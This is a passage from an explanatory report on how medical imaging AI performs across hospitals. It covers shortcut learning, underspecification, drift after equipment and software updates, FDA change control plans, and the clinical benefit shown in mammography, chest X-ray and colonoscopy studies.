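| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each network trained at one hospital did worse on images from the other. The network trained on both hospitals (bottom row) scored 0.931 on their combined images, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals' images separately.

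AUC is calculated from pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without. In nearly three-quarters of the pairs in the combined test set, the patient with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the patient without it came from NIH. A network that recognizes the hospital can rank all of those pairs correctly without using any evidence of disease. Zech's team checked this by ranking Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients without using the images, which gave an AUC of 0.861.

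The team trained another network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the picture to mark left or right, but most regions of a typical image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

The team then varied how useful the clue was. They drew samples of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the trained network's AUC was nearly the same on new patients from those hospitals (0.739) as in Indiana (0.732). When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new patients from those two hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The rise is well established, but the fall is less certain because Indiana had only 39 X-rays with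 pneumonia, and the 95% confidence interval for the 0.641 runs from 0.552 to 0.730.

These data also contain a real example of the prevalence effect. The network trained at Mount Sinai had a PPV of 48% there and 1.4% at NIH. The difference in prevalence would by itself have lowered the PPV to about 2%, and a drop in specificity from 43% to 18% lowered it further. The team reset the threshold for each test set to keep sensitivity at about 95%, but a hospital using a product with a fixed threshold would not do this. Part of the difference in prevalence came from labeling, because the program that labeled Mount Sinai's X-rays counted a case as positive whenever the radiologist's report raised pneumonia as a possibility.

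A shortcut can exist inside a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly identified whether a portable X-ray came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department in all 6,254 test images. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive held one department's images with black and white reversed, which the researchers noticed only afterward. Because pneumonia was more common on the wards, a network could use these differences to predict it and do well on tests at Mount Sinai until the hospital replaced the machines.

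Testing at other hospitals doesn't expose every shortcut either. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by putting a tube into the chest, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs also show a tube. Zech and colleagues point out that a network might learn to look for the tube. It could then do well at many hospitals and still miss a collapsed lung in a patient who has just arrived and doesn't have a tube yet.

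Researchers can measure how much a network relies on such clues by comparing patients who share them. Van Calster and colleagues describe a network that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. When researchers matched patients with and without fractures on age, sex, weight for height, pain and recent falls, the AUC dropped to 0.67. When they also matched on hospital variables, such as the scanner model and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52, hardly better than guessing. Very little of the network's original performance seems to have come from detecting the fracture itself.

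### Collapsed lungs at three hospitals

*Toward Stronger FDA Approval Standards for AI Medical Devices* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that was part of the team's audit of 130 devices. The team trained three networks to detect collapsed lungs, one each on X-rays from NIH, Stanford and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and tested each network at all three sites. Accuracy was substantially lower at the sites where a network had not been trained. Stanford HAI's *Are Medical AI Devices Evaluated Appropriately?* (2021) reports a drop of almost 10% for the Stanford network.

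The networks also differed in how much their accuracy varied by race. Among the Boston patients, the network trained in Boston had an AUC 0.024 higher for white patients than for Black patients. For the other two networks, the gap was 0.043 and 0.109. A hospital could therefore introduce a racial disparity by adopting software from elsewhere, even if the software had looked fair where it was built.

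Wu's team attributes the variation to differences in patient demographics. That may be right, but hospitals also differ in their machines, procedures and labels. Switching hospitals changes all of these at once, so the experiment is good evidence that accuracy drops but weak evidence of why. Like Zech's, it tested research models, not cleared products.

### Networks with the same score and different behavior

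Shortcuts come from the data, so anyone who trains a similar network on the same images can expect a similar flaw, while other flaws depend partly on chance.

Suppose patients with an eye disease always have both tiny red dots and a slight change in the retina's background color in the training images. One network might rely on the dots and another on the color. They would get the same score on a test set from the same clinics, because the two signs always appear together there. A camera with a different color balance would cause errors only in the second network.

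D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. They trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease, using the same design and training images and changing only the random numbers that set each network's starting point for the last stage of training. The networks' AUCs were close together on the standard test set of 3,712 cases. The AUCs varied more on 287 cases from a type of camera that was absent from training, and the smaller sample did not easily explain the difference (p = 0.007).

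The team also compared how well the probabilities from two of the networks matched the actual rate of disease. The two networks did about equally well on each of the four familiar camera types, but quite differently on the fifth. A buyer could not have foreseen this difference from the ordinary test results.

In a parallel experiment with ten networks for skin conditions, accuracy within one skin type varied more between networks than expected, but D'Amour and colleagues treat this result as exploratory. The eye experiment is better evidence, although it covers only one new camera.

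A maker that trains several networks and submits the one with the best test score has no particular reason to think that network will work best at other hospitals. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which check a network on conditions chosen to expose a particular weakness, such as an unfamiliar camera. A stress test can rule out a network that relies on color, but only if someone has thought of color as a possible problem.

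### Foundation models

Developers hope that a foundation model's broad initial training, called pretraining, will make it less dependent on where the images came from. Results from 2026 only partly support this.

*nnFoundation* (2026) tested software that outlines structures on three-dimensional scans, using a score on which 1 means perfect overlap with the reference outline. A pretrained network scored 0.882 on data like its training data and 0.833 on data from a center not represented in its training data. The same design without pretraining scored 0.876 and 0.796. Pretraining therefore reduced the drop by about two-fifths, but it had hardly any effect on the score for familiar data, so an ordinary test on such data would have shown little of the benefit.

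Nguyen, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Foundation Models for Mammography under Domain Shift*, compared 15 foundation models on 15 collections of mammograms from 12 countries or regions. They kept each model fixed and trained a simple classifier on top of it, using one collection for each task. On the other collections, the average AUC was 0.092 lower both for breast density and for BI-RADS, the scale on which radiologists rate how suspicious a mammogram looks. For cancer, it was 0.017 higher. This doesn't show that cancer detection is unaffected by a change of site, because some collections were easier than others and they defined cancer differently. In the Vietnamese collection, for example, a "cancer" was a mammogram to which a radiologist had given the top BI-RADS rating.

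Training on more medical images did not reliably improve accuracy. DINOv3, a model trained on ordinary pictures, had an average AUC of 0.677 for cancer on outside collections. Further training on a large American collection of mammograms lowered this to 0.626. The BI-RADS results also got worse, and the breast density results improved only marginally. The best models had learned from mammograms paired with text, such as radiologists' reports, but their accuracy still varied considerably between collections.

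Models that classify blood cells lost much more. In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026), 15 models scored between 0.98 and 0.997 out of 1 on familiar data, then lost between 34% and 72% on other collections. The model that ranked first on familiar data ranked tenth on one of the other collections. By contrast, Nguyen and colleagues found that the BI-RADS ranking on familiar data was a good guide to the ranking elsewhere. The blood cell ranking was probably a worse guide because the test on familiar data was too easy. When every model scores nearly 1, their order has little to do with how well they would classify another laboratory's images.

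### The range to expect at the next hospital

Makers usually report sensitivity with a confidence interval, which a buyer can easily mistake for the range of sensitivity to expect at a new hospital.

Suppose software catches 135 of 150 diseased patients, a sensitivity of 90%. The standard error is the square root of 0.9 × 0.1 / 150, or 2.4 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval is about plus or minus 5 points. This interval accounts for chance in which patients were tested. It assumes future patients will come from the same population and be scanned in the same way.

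Suppose that true sensitivity varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 7 points. The two sources of uncertainty combine to give √(2.4² + 7²), or 7.4 points. The 95% range for a new hospital is then nearly ±15 points, from about 75% to almost 100%, which is three times as wide as the interval in the maker's summary.

Testing more patients would barely narrow the range for a new hospital. With 1,500 diseased patients, the confidence interval shrinks to about plus or minus 1.5 points, but that range is still about plus or minus 14. The calculation assumes that 90% is close to the average across hospitals. If all the patients came from one hospital, that hospital might be unusually easy or hard, and the range grows to about plus or minus 20 points.

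The 7-point figure is an assumption, because few products have been through enough comparable tests to measure it. It is not excessive, given that sensitivity ranged from 55% to 83% in the three hospital tests of Aidoc's neck fracture software, although the hospitals did not all count the same fractures.

Van Calster and colleagues give an example from outside imaging, a model that predicts which COVID-19 patients will die in the hospital. Researchers tested it on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. The pooled AUC was 0.77, but the 95% prediction interval, the range to expect for a new group, ran from 0.63 to 0.87. The predicted number of deaths was even less reliable. The ratio of actual to predicted deaths could range from 0.23 to 1.89, so a new hospital might see anywhere from less than a quarter to nearly twice the number of deaths predicted.

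### Can a model be validated?

Van Calster and colleagues conclude that no prediction model is ever truly validated, because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time. A test at one hospital shows only how the model performed there during that period. They argue that even good, consistent results at dozens of varied sites would not guarantee good performance at the next one. They would stop calling models "externally valid" and have each hospital study a model locally before using it.

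*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* notes that "validation" has no agreed definition and that people may wrongly take it as a sign of approval for clinical use. A model can go through validation and perform badly in it.

One could reply that no evidence guarantees future performance, and that data from many hospitals make the problem smaller. Van Calster and colleagues accept much of this, calling consistent results from dozens of sites important and reassuring. Zech's results also offer some support. The network trained on two hospitals had the largest drop in AUC between those hospitals and Indiana, but it also had the highest AUC in Indiana, at 0.815, compared with 0.725 and 0.756 for the other networks. Indiana had so few pneumonia cases that these differences could be due to chance. Still, a hospital there would care about the network's accuracy on its own patients, and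 a large drop from an inflated score elsewhere would not harm it by itself.

Training a product on data from many hospitals can make it less sensitive to the differences between them. If this cut the standard deviation in the example above from 7 points to 3, the range for a new hospital would narrow from about 15 points either way to 8. Testing at many hospitals lets the buyer see how much accuracy varies between them, but doesn't reduce that variation.

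The number of hospitals is a poor measure of how varied a dataset is, however. The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive of tumor samples, draws on more than 140 institutions. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) explains that each of the archive's site codes stands for one institution and one type of cancer. A network that recognizes the source of a slide can therefore identify the type of cancer without analyzing the tissue. The same paper cites a test of 20 pathology foundation models on data from 34 medical centers, which found that the models remained sensitive to differences unrelated to biology.

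Measured accuracy also depends on how developers split the data. Pooling images from ten hospitals and testing on a random tenth is still internal validation, and any shortcut the software learned in training will also work in the test. *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* makes this point about scanners. Van Calster and colleagues recommend the better method of training on all sites but one, testing on the one left out, and repeating this for each site. Ten hospitals then give ten results, each from a hospital the software was not trained on.

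A buyer needs those separate results because an average of 90% could come from ten hospitals near 90% or from eight at 95% and two at 70%. Windecker and colleagues found that FDA's website often lacks such detail, so a hospital will usually have to ask the maker for it. If none of the sites resembles the hospital in its patients and scanners, the hospital will still need a local test, even if it has results from every site and they are all good.

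## Drift, software updates and changes to a cleared device

A local test shows how a product performs at a hospital at the time of the test. Performance can change afterward, which researchers call drift. The patients and their images may change, the hospital may upgrade its imaging equipment, or the maker may replace the software with a new version under the same name.

### New patients and new images

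If an emergency department starts scanning every older patient who falls, a smaller share of its head CTs will show a bleed, so a smaller share of the software's flags will be right. If these patients' bleeds are smaller, sensitivity will probably fall too.

Researchers encountered a similar change when they moved Google's mammography system from stored images to live ones in the UK's National Health Service. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that on 115,973 stored mammograms, version 1.2 had a sensitivity of 54.1%, against 43.7% for the first human reader, and a specificity of 94.3%, against 95.2%. The team then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care. The data had shifted, and the system needed a new threshold.

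This is not purely drift, because live use can involve different machines as well as later dates. But some delay is unavoidable in breast screening. The researchers followed women for 39 months to find out who had cancer, so the stored mammograms were more than three years old by the time all the outcomes were known. A threshold chosen on such images may already be out of date.

### An upgrade to the mammography machines

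The clearest case of drift caused by equipment comes from north-east Scotland. Researchers there ran Mia, a CE-marked product from Kheiron Medical Technologies, on 55,916 breast screening examinations from 2016 to 2019. The region used five mammography machines of the same make and model. The researchers ran Mia after the fact, so its results did not affect the women's care.

At the maker's standard threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women for more tests, while the screening service had recalled 5.0%. Mia's AUC was 0.95, so it ranked the images well, but the threshold was far too low for these machines. Kheiron had trained and tested Mia on images from several manufacturers' machines, but not from this model.

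Kheiron then calculated a threshold for the site, which exposed another problem. Mia's monthly recall rate jumped partway through the study on four of the five machines, at a different date on each. Each jump coincided with an upgrade of the machine's own software from version 1.7 to 1.8. The monthly rate ranged from 8.3% to 13.2% before the upgrade and from 23.8% to 38.6% afterward. The fifth machine did not get the upgrade during the study.

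The machines were upgraded on different dates, which makes this unusually good evidence that the upgrades caused the change. A shift in which women came for screening is unlikely to have coincided with each machine's upgrade. Mia itself stayed the same throughout. The first human reader's recall rate, sensitivity and specificity barely changed, so the problem would not have shown up in the radiologists' own results.

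Kheiron fixed the problem by setting one threshold for images made before the upgrade (0.27) and another for those made after it (0.43). On examinations it had not used to set these thresholds, Mia then recalled 13.0% of women and detected 91.4% of the cancers that screening had found. The first reader recalled 5.4% and detected 86.1%.

Resetting a threshold takes a lot of data. Only 66 of the 450 cancers came from upgraded machines, and the team had to give Kheiron 35 additional cancer cases to get a stable threshold. At the study's cancer rate, a service would have to screen about 4,300 women to find 35 cancers, which would take this whole region nearly three months. Meanwhile, the service would have to switch the AI off or run it with the wrong threshold.

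The study covers one product in one region, and the size of the jump may be unusual, but the conditions for it are common. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* (2026) describes a collection of about 40,000 mammography studies in which images from one manufacturer alone came from at least nine combinations of software versions, including 1.7 and 1.8. It warns that such differences can change the images an AI tool receives. The upgrade in Scotland produced so many false alarms that a screening service would soon notice. An upgrade that lowered scores would lead to missed cancers, which could take years to discover.

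### A new version of the software

University Hospitals in Cleveland uses an AI tool to measure calcium in the heart's arteries on low-dose CT scans taken for lung cancer screening. More calcium means a higher score and a higher risk of a heart attack. The tool's maker replaced version 1.3 with version 1.4 across the hospital system, promising better diagnostic performance and detection of stents, the metal tubes that hold an artery open.

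Carey's *Opportunistic screening leads to AI performance discovery* reports that radiologists ran both versions on the scans of 110 patients from November 2025. The new version recognized 8 of 10 stents, while the old one recognized none. But among patients without stents, the mean calcium score fell 36%, from 452.7 to 288.5. Eighteen patients moved from the moderate risk category to the minimal one, and one moved there from severe. Doctors use these categories when deciding whether to recommend a statin.

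The two versions disagree, but that doesn't by itself prove that the new one is wrong. The researchers say that version 1.4 underestimates calcium, but they judged it against version 1.3. The radiologists preferred the older version's results in most cases, which is some evidence in its favor, although the preference was subjective. A separate heart CT, taken specifically to measure calcium, would be a better standard.

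Even if version 1.4 is more accurate than version 1.3, a switch without warning can mislead doctors who compare a patient's old and new scores, as a change of plaque software can. A hospital that changes supplier at least knows it has bought a different product. Going back to version 1.3 was not automatic, and when the researchers presented their results, the hospital and the maker were still discussing what to do.

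Many updates improve the device. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) notes that makers of cleared mammography products update them regularly, and cites a comparison of two successive versions in which the newer one had higher sensitivity than human readers.

### How a change control plan works

According to the Congressional Research Service, FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to remain largely unchanged in use. A maker must normally get a new clearance before releasing a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, as Aidoc did for the 2024 version of its neck fracture software.

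The Cleveland maker used a newer route, the predetermined change control plan (PCCP). FDA proposed the idea in 2019 and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. The maker submits the plan with the device, and FDA authorizes both together. FDA explained what a plan should contain in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), and FDA's current edition, from August 2025, keeps the same three parts. For the bleed software, they might look like this:

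1. The description of modifications lists each planned change, such as retraining the network on new scans to reduce false flags. It also gives the expected frequency of updates, whether they install automatically and whether every hospital will get the same one.
2. The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the network, test it and release the update. It sets the pass mark in advance. For example, the new version might have to raise fewer false flags while its sensitivity stays within 2 percentage points of the original's.
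3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

After clearance, the maker retrains the network and tests it on scans kept out of training. If the new version passes, the maker documents the result in its own quality records and releases the update. FDA has reviewed the method and the pass mark, but does not review the result before hospitals start using the new version. If the version fails, the maker should record the failure and not release the update. The maker may repeat the test only if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan.

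Under the guidance, makers should compare each new version with both the original device and the latest version. This is sensible because the comparison with the original stops small permitted losses from adding up across updates, as they can along a chain of 510(k) clearances.

FDA illustrates the limits of a plan with invented products:

| Product | Change | New submission? |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for unstable patients | Retraining cuts false alarms and sensitivity stays within the agreed margin | No |
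| Alarm for unstable patients | The retrained network can also predict instability before it starts, and the maker wants to advertise this | Yes |
| Skin lesion software | It runs on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's specifications | No |
| Skin lesion software | It accepts images from a heat-sensing camera that the plan did not mention | Yes |
| Skin lesion software | Patients use it themselves | Yes |
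| Ventilator advice | The maker makes a planned change but tests it against a different reference standard | Yes |

If a maker departs from its plan, the device generally becomes adulterated and misbranded, and selling it is illegal. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) notes that most changes to the plan itself also need a new submission.

FDA recommends that the labeling tell users that the device has a predetermined change control plan. After an update, the labeling should explain what changed, which data the maker used and how the device now performs. The 2024 guidance is less clear about whether a hospital can refuse an update, which it mentions only in a list of questions for makers to consider. The list also includes whether makers will be able to restore the previous version and whether they will rerun earlier patients' scans.

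Most AI devices still don't have a predetermined change control plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) found plans for 28 of 168 AI devices from 2024, or 17%. Fifteen of the 28 devices were in radiology.

### The June 2026 device class

Some of these recommendations are now binding for one type of software. In September 2022, Caption Health submitted a De Novo request to FDA for a program that estimates ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. FDA granted the request in February 2023. On June 17, 2026, it added the resulting device class to the regulations through a Federal Register order, *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026). The class covers software that uses machine learning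 to take measurements from medical images and that has a change control plan.

The order lists two risks of the plan, that an update FDA agreed to in advance may make the output inaccurate and that users may misunderstand what has changed. The special controls therefore require the maker to document its planned changes, its test methods and the risks of each change. The labeling must include a version history, a summary of current performance and an explanation of how users will learn of updates. The order does not give hospitals a right to delay an update or return to an earlier version.

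Other makers can now use Caption Health's program as a predicate and take the 510(k) route. The rules for that program's device class will not determine what users of triage or detection software learn about updates, because those products are covered by separate rules.

### The dispute over updates

Supporters of these plans argue that a single test before sale is a poor fit for AI. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* says this is because AI models evolve as they meet new data, but none of the products above changed by itself in use. A better reason, which the Scottish case supports, is that a fixed product can go wrong because its surroundings change, and somebody then has to adjust it. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* (2026), a white paper from the surgical society SAGES, warns that without such plans, regulatory review could delay improvements.

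The cost of a new assessment in Europe often leads companies to leave a model unchanged after they sell it, even as its accuracy declines, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (2026). The EU's AI Act already lets makers carry out changes they defined in advance without a new assessment, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that it is unsettled how precisely they must define those changes. The proposed reform would add predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) to the device rules as well. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalized a document on how agencies can adopt such plans.

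A plan can cover only changes that the maker foresaw. Kheiron could have planned for new versions of mammography software and supplied a new threshold without waiting for a regulator. If it had not foreseen those versions, a plan for retraining would not have helped.

Hospitals may end up with a version whose test results no regulator has examined. FDA refused to let Harrison.ai release new products based on an earlier clearance, partly because experienced companies still submit inadequate tests. A change control plan partly addresses this concern, since FDA approves the test design beforehand and the product keeps its intended use. It doesn't ensure that the maker runs the tests well or that the test scans resemble a particular hospital's. The Cleveland tool may have passed every test in its plan and still performed worse on that hospital's low-dose scans.

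Publishing the results of each update would help. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (2026) reports them for an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The update plan required the new version to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original, and to do no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients.

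### When a changed device is still the cleared device

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, a maker needs no new 510(k) for a change that is consistent with its predetermined change control plan, provided that the device would remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. The maker can therefore sell the updated version under the existing clearance. But under the same section, FDA may not use the updated version as a predicate, so a company claiming equivalence must compare its product with the version that existed before any changes under the plan.

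This rule keeps versions that FDA has not reviewed from becoming the standard for other products. However, if the maker later obtains a new clearance for the updated device, that version can serve as a predicate. FDA's 2024 guidance says the agency will then look at the device's current performance, but does not intend to review again whether the earlier changes were adequate.

A device can remain legally the same while its performance changes, so a hospital needs a different test of whether it is still the same device. In Scotland the AI software was identical before and after the upgrade, yet its recall rate roughly tripled. In Cleveland the software changed and its scores fell by a third, yet a change consistent with the plan would leave the clearance intact. Evidence of accuracy applies only to the software version, threshold and imaging equipment that were tested. When one of these changes,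 the old figures are only a reasonable guess at current performance.

Hospitals can check an update without repeating the whole local test by running the old and new versions on the same stored scans, as the Cleveland radiologists did, and reviewing the cases where the two disagree. Suppose the old version catches 92 of 100 bleeds and the new one catches 85. That gap could easily be chance if each version was tested on a different group of 100 patients with bleeds. But if both were tested on the same 100 patients, the new version might miss 8 bleeds that the old one caught and catch 1 that the old one missed. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. A hospital can run this check before the new version goes live only if the maker announces the update in advance and lets the hospital keep the old version until the check is done.

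## Accuracy compared with benefit to patients

An accurate flag helps a patient only if it leads someone to act differently and the change improves the patient's health. Suppose the head CT software correctly flags 90 of 100 bleeds. Radiologists would have opened 60 of those 90 scans just as soon without the flag, so they read only 30 earlier. Half of those 30 patients have a kind of bleed for which earlier treatment matters. Treatment starts earlier for 10 of these 15, while the other 5 wait for a surgeon. If earlier treatment saves one patient in ten from death or disability, one of the 90 correctly flagged patients benefits.

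These fractions are invented, but with any plausible ones, better accuracy can add little. Raising the software's sensitivity from 90% to 95% would increase the number saved from 1 to about 1.06. Finding a surgeon for the other five patients would increase it to 1.5. Any harm from false flags, such as the delay to other patients' scans, must be subtracted from the total.

### Faster reports on chest X-rays

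An English trial, LungIMPACT, measured several of these steps separately. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 93,326 chest X-rays requested by family doctors and other primary care staff at five National Health Service trusts. Qure.ai's qXR software checked every X-ray for abnormalities, and whoever reported the X-ray could see its findings. On randomly chosen days, the software also alerted staff to suspicious X-rays so that they could report those first. The trial therefore tested the effect of reordering the queue and can't show what would happen without AI.

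| Median time from X-ray | With prioritization | Without |
|---|---|---|
| To the report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| To a CT scan, if within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| To the start of cancer treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

Only the difference in reporting time was statistically significant. Patients got their reports 13 hours sooner but then waited just as long for a CT scan. Poor accuracy is unlikely to explain the unchanged wait, because a companion study, *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*, reports that the tool had high sensitivity and specificity in earlier tests.

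Some of the same researchers had previously run a smaller trial in which a radiographer reported the X-ray immediately and could send the patient for a CT scan the same day. This changed the step where patients had been waiting, and the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. The trial included only 49 cancers, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

A correct flag can also fail to help a patient because the person reading the image rejects it. In LungIMPACT, 53 of the 558 patients with lung cancer had an X-ray that the software had marked as abnormal and the human reporter had called normal. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days for patients whose X-ray was marked as abnormal by both the software and the reporter. Some of the rejected flags may have been for an unrelated finding, and Woznitza and colleagues knew of only a few definite errors by reporters.

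Reporters also had good reason to reject many flags. Experts reviewed 26,505 X-rays on which the software and the report disagreed, and found nothing to act on in 81% of them. (The paper's abstract gives 6,750 cases with actionable findings, but this seems to include 1,756 disagreements that nobody reviewed. The detailed results add up to 4,994.)

### Computer-aided detection in mammography

Mammography has the longest record of software that did well in tests but disappointed in practice. In 1998, FDA granted premarket approval to the first CADe product for mammograms, R2 Technology's ImageChecker, so weak 510(k) review does not explain the disappointing results. The favorable evidence came from collected sets of mammograms, on which the software marked cancers that radiologists might overlook.

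Radiologists used CADe software on fewer than 5% of US screening mammograms in 2001. Medicare increased its payment for CADe in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it on 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population.

In 2007, researchers with the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a federally funded network of mammography registries, published the first large study of ImageChecker's effect in ordinary practice. They had data on 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities started using ImageChecker during that time, so the researchers could compare those facilities' results before and after.

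| At the seven facilities | Before CADe | After CADe |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

The fall in specificity and the rise in biopsies were too large to be chance. The rise in sensitivity could have been chance, because only 156 women screened with the software turned out to have cancer. Assuming the rise was real, the researchers estimated that CADe led to about 157 extra recalls and 15 extra biopsies for each additional cancer detected.

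In 2015 the consortium published a larger comparison that addressed two reasonable objections from defenders of CADe, that the earlier study covered the first months of use and that its mammograms were mostly on film. The new comparison covered 495,818 digital mammograms read with CADe and 129,807 read without it, by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities from 2003 to 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, and specificity was 91.6% with it and 91.4% without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Excluding each radiologist's first year with the software did not change the results.

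The researchers also looked at 107 radiologists who had read some mammograms with CADe and some without. These radiologists caught 83.3% of cancers with the software and 89.6% without it. This result is worrying, but it comes from a subgroup, and radiologists may have used CADe more often on difficult cases. The safer conclusion is that the software did not help. The researchers estimated that Americans were paying more than $400 million a year for CADe.

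### What reader studies leave out

To show the FDA that clinicians perform better with their software, makers usually run a reader study, in which clinicians read a fixed set of cases with and without the software. The strengths of this design are that the researchers know which patients had the disease, every clinician reads the same cases, and a few hundred cases may be enough. A product that doesn't help under these conditions is unlikely to help elsewhere.

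*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003), one of these studies from the CADe era, shows how the choice of cases affects the result. In the study, 19 radiologists read 120 sets of mammograms, including 31 on which screening had found nothing but the woman later developed cancer. With CADe, the radiologists caught 42.1% of the cancers, up from 32.2%. They also recalled 23.9% of the women without cancer, up from 16.9%.

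Across all the readings, this comes to 58 more cancers caught and 118 more false recalls, or about two false recalls for each extra cancer caught. Many doctors would accept that ratio, but a quarter of these women had cancer, compared with perhaps 5 in 1,000 in ordinary screening. If radiologists responded to the software the same way in ordinary screening, they would make about 140 false recalls for each extra cancer caught. That happens to be close to the 157 that the consortium estimated from practice, although the 31 cancers in the reader study were unusually hard to see.

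An enriched set probably changes the readers' behavior too. A radiologist who knows that many of the cases contain cancer has more reason to consider each mark carefully than one who has dismissed several hundred false marks since the last one that was cancer. Readers in a study also have no patients waiting and no phone calls to answer.

Radiologists taking part in research also know that someone is checking their work. In a study of AI-supported mammography reported by Diagnostic Imaging (2026), the researchers acknowledged that the radiologists knew about a safeguard review in the AI workflow, which may have affected how many women they recalled.

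### How radiologists respond to the software

Radiologists can follow a wrong suggestion from software even when they would have been right on their own, a tendency called automation bias. In a 2023 experiment in Cologne, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 46%.

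The bias also affects how radiologists treat findings the software has not marked. In an earlier reader study of CADe, radiologists were significantly less likely to act on a visible cancer without calcium deposits if the software had not marked it. This could explain why the 107 radiologists in the 2015 study did worse with CADe. The bias also matters for triage software, which is designed on the assumption that radiologists will read unflagged scans as carefully as before.

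The size of the bias in daily work is unknown. The Cologne experiment contained far more wrong suggestions than a good product would make, and radiologists may learn when to distrust a product they use every day. A newer experiment on automation bias in mammography, reported by Diagnostic Imaging (2026), does not show whether they do, because its readers had little experience with AI.

The average effect on a group of radiologists can also hide large differences between them. In the 2003 reader study, CADe raised the sensitivity of 17 of the 19 radiologists, by 11% to 88% of their starting figure. All 19 recalled more healthy women. A 2024 experiment with 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays found that AI helped some and made others worse. Years of experience, specialty and previous use of AI did not reliably predict who would benefit. A department with five radiologists therefore can't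 count on getting the average improvement reported in a manufacturer's reader study.

### Polyps in colonoscopy

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software draws a box around possible growths on the live video. Researchers have tested it in dozens of randomized trials, usually by comparing the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

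In early trials, doctors found adenomas in more patients when they used the software. In a Chinese trial of 1,058 patients, published in 2019, the rates were 29.1% with the software and 20.3% without it. A 2023 meta-analysis of 21 trials with 18,232 patients found rates of 44.0% and 35.9%.

Most of the additional adenomas were tiny, and few tiny adenomas become cancer. The meta-analysis found no clear increase in detection of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, and doctors using the software removed more harmless polyps. In a Spanish trial of 3,213 people with a positive stool test, doctors found advanced growths or cancers in 34.8% of patients with the software and 34.6% without it.

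Results in ordinary practice have been mixed. When Stanford University introduced the software in routine colonoscopies, the detection rate was about 40% with it and about 42% without it. In a UK National Health Service trial also meant to resemble normal practice, the software raised the rate from 48.4% to 56.6%. Doctors in these studies know when the software is on, so part of any difference may come from how carefully they look when someone is measuring them.

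A higher detection rate could still prevent cancer, since patients of doctors who find more adenomas are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. But those doctors may be better at finding every kind of growth, including large, flat ones. Software could raise the detection rate by finding more tiny polyps and have much less effect on cancer. Finding extra polyps can also lead to more frequent colonoscopies. In 2025, a guideline panel for the medical journal *BMJ* weakly recommended against routine use of the software, while the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation.

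### The MASAI trial

Modern mammography AI has better evidence behind it than CADe had. The Swedish MASAI trial randomized 105,934 women. Two radiologists read every mammogram in the control group, as is usual in Europe. In the other group, the AI determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and marked suspicious areas for them. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that this reduced the reading work by 44% and increased the number of cancers found by 29%.

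Finding more cancers does not necessarily benefit the women screened, because some breast cancers grow too slowly to ever cause harm. The trial's main measure was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that surface between screening rounds. This rate should fall if AI finds dangerous cancers that radiologists would have missed.

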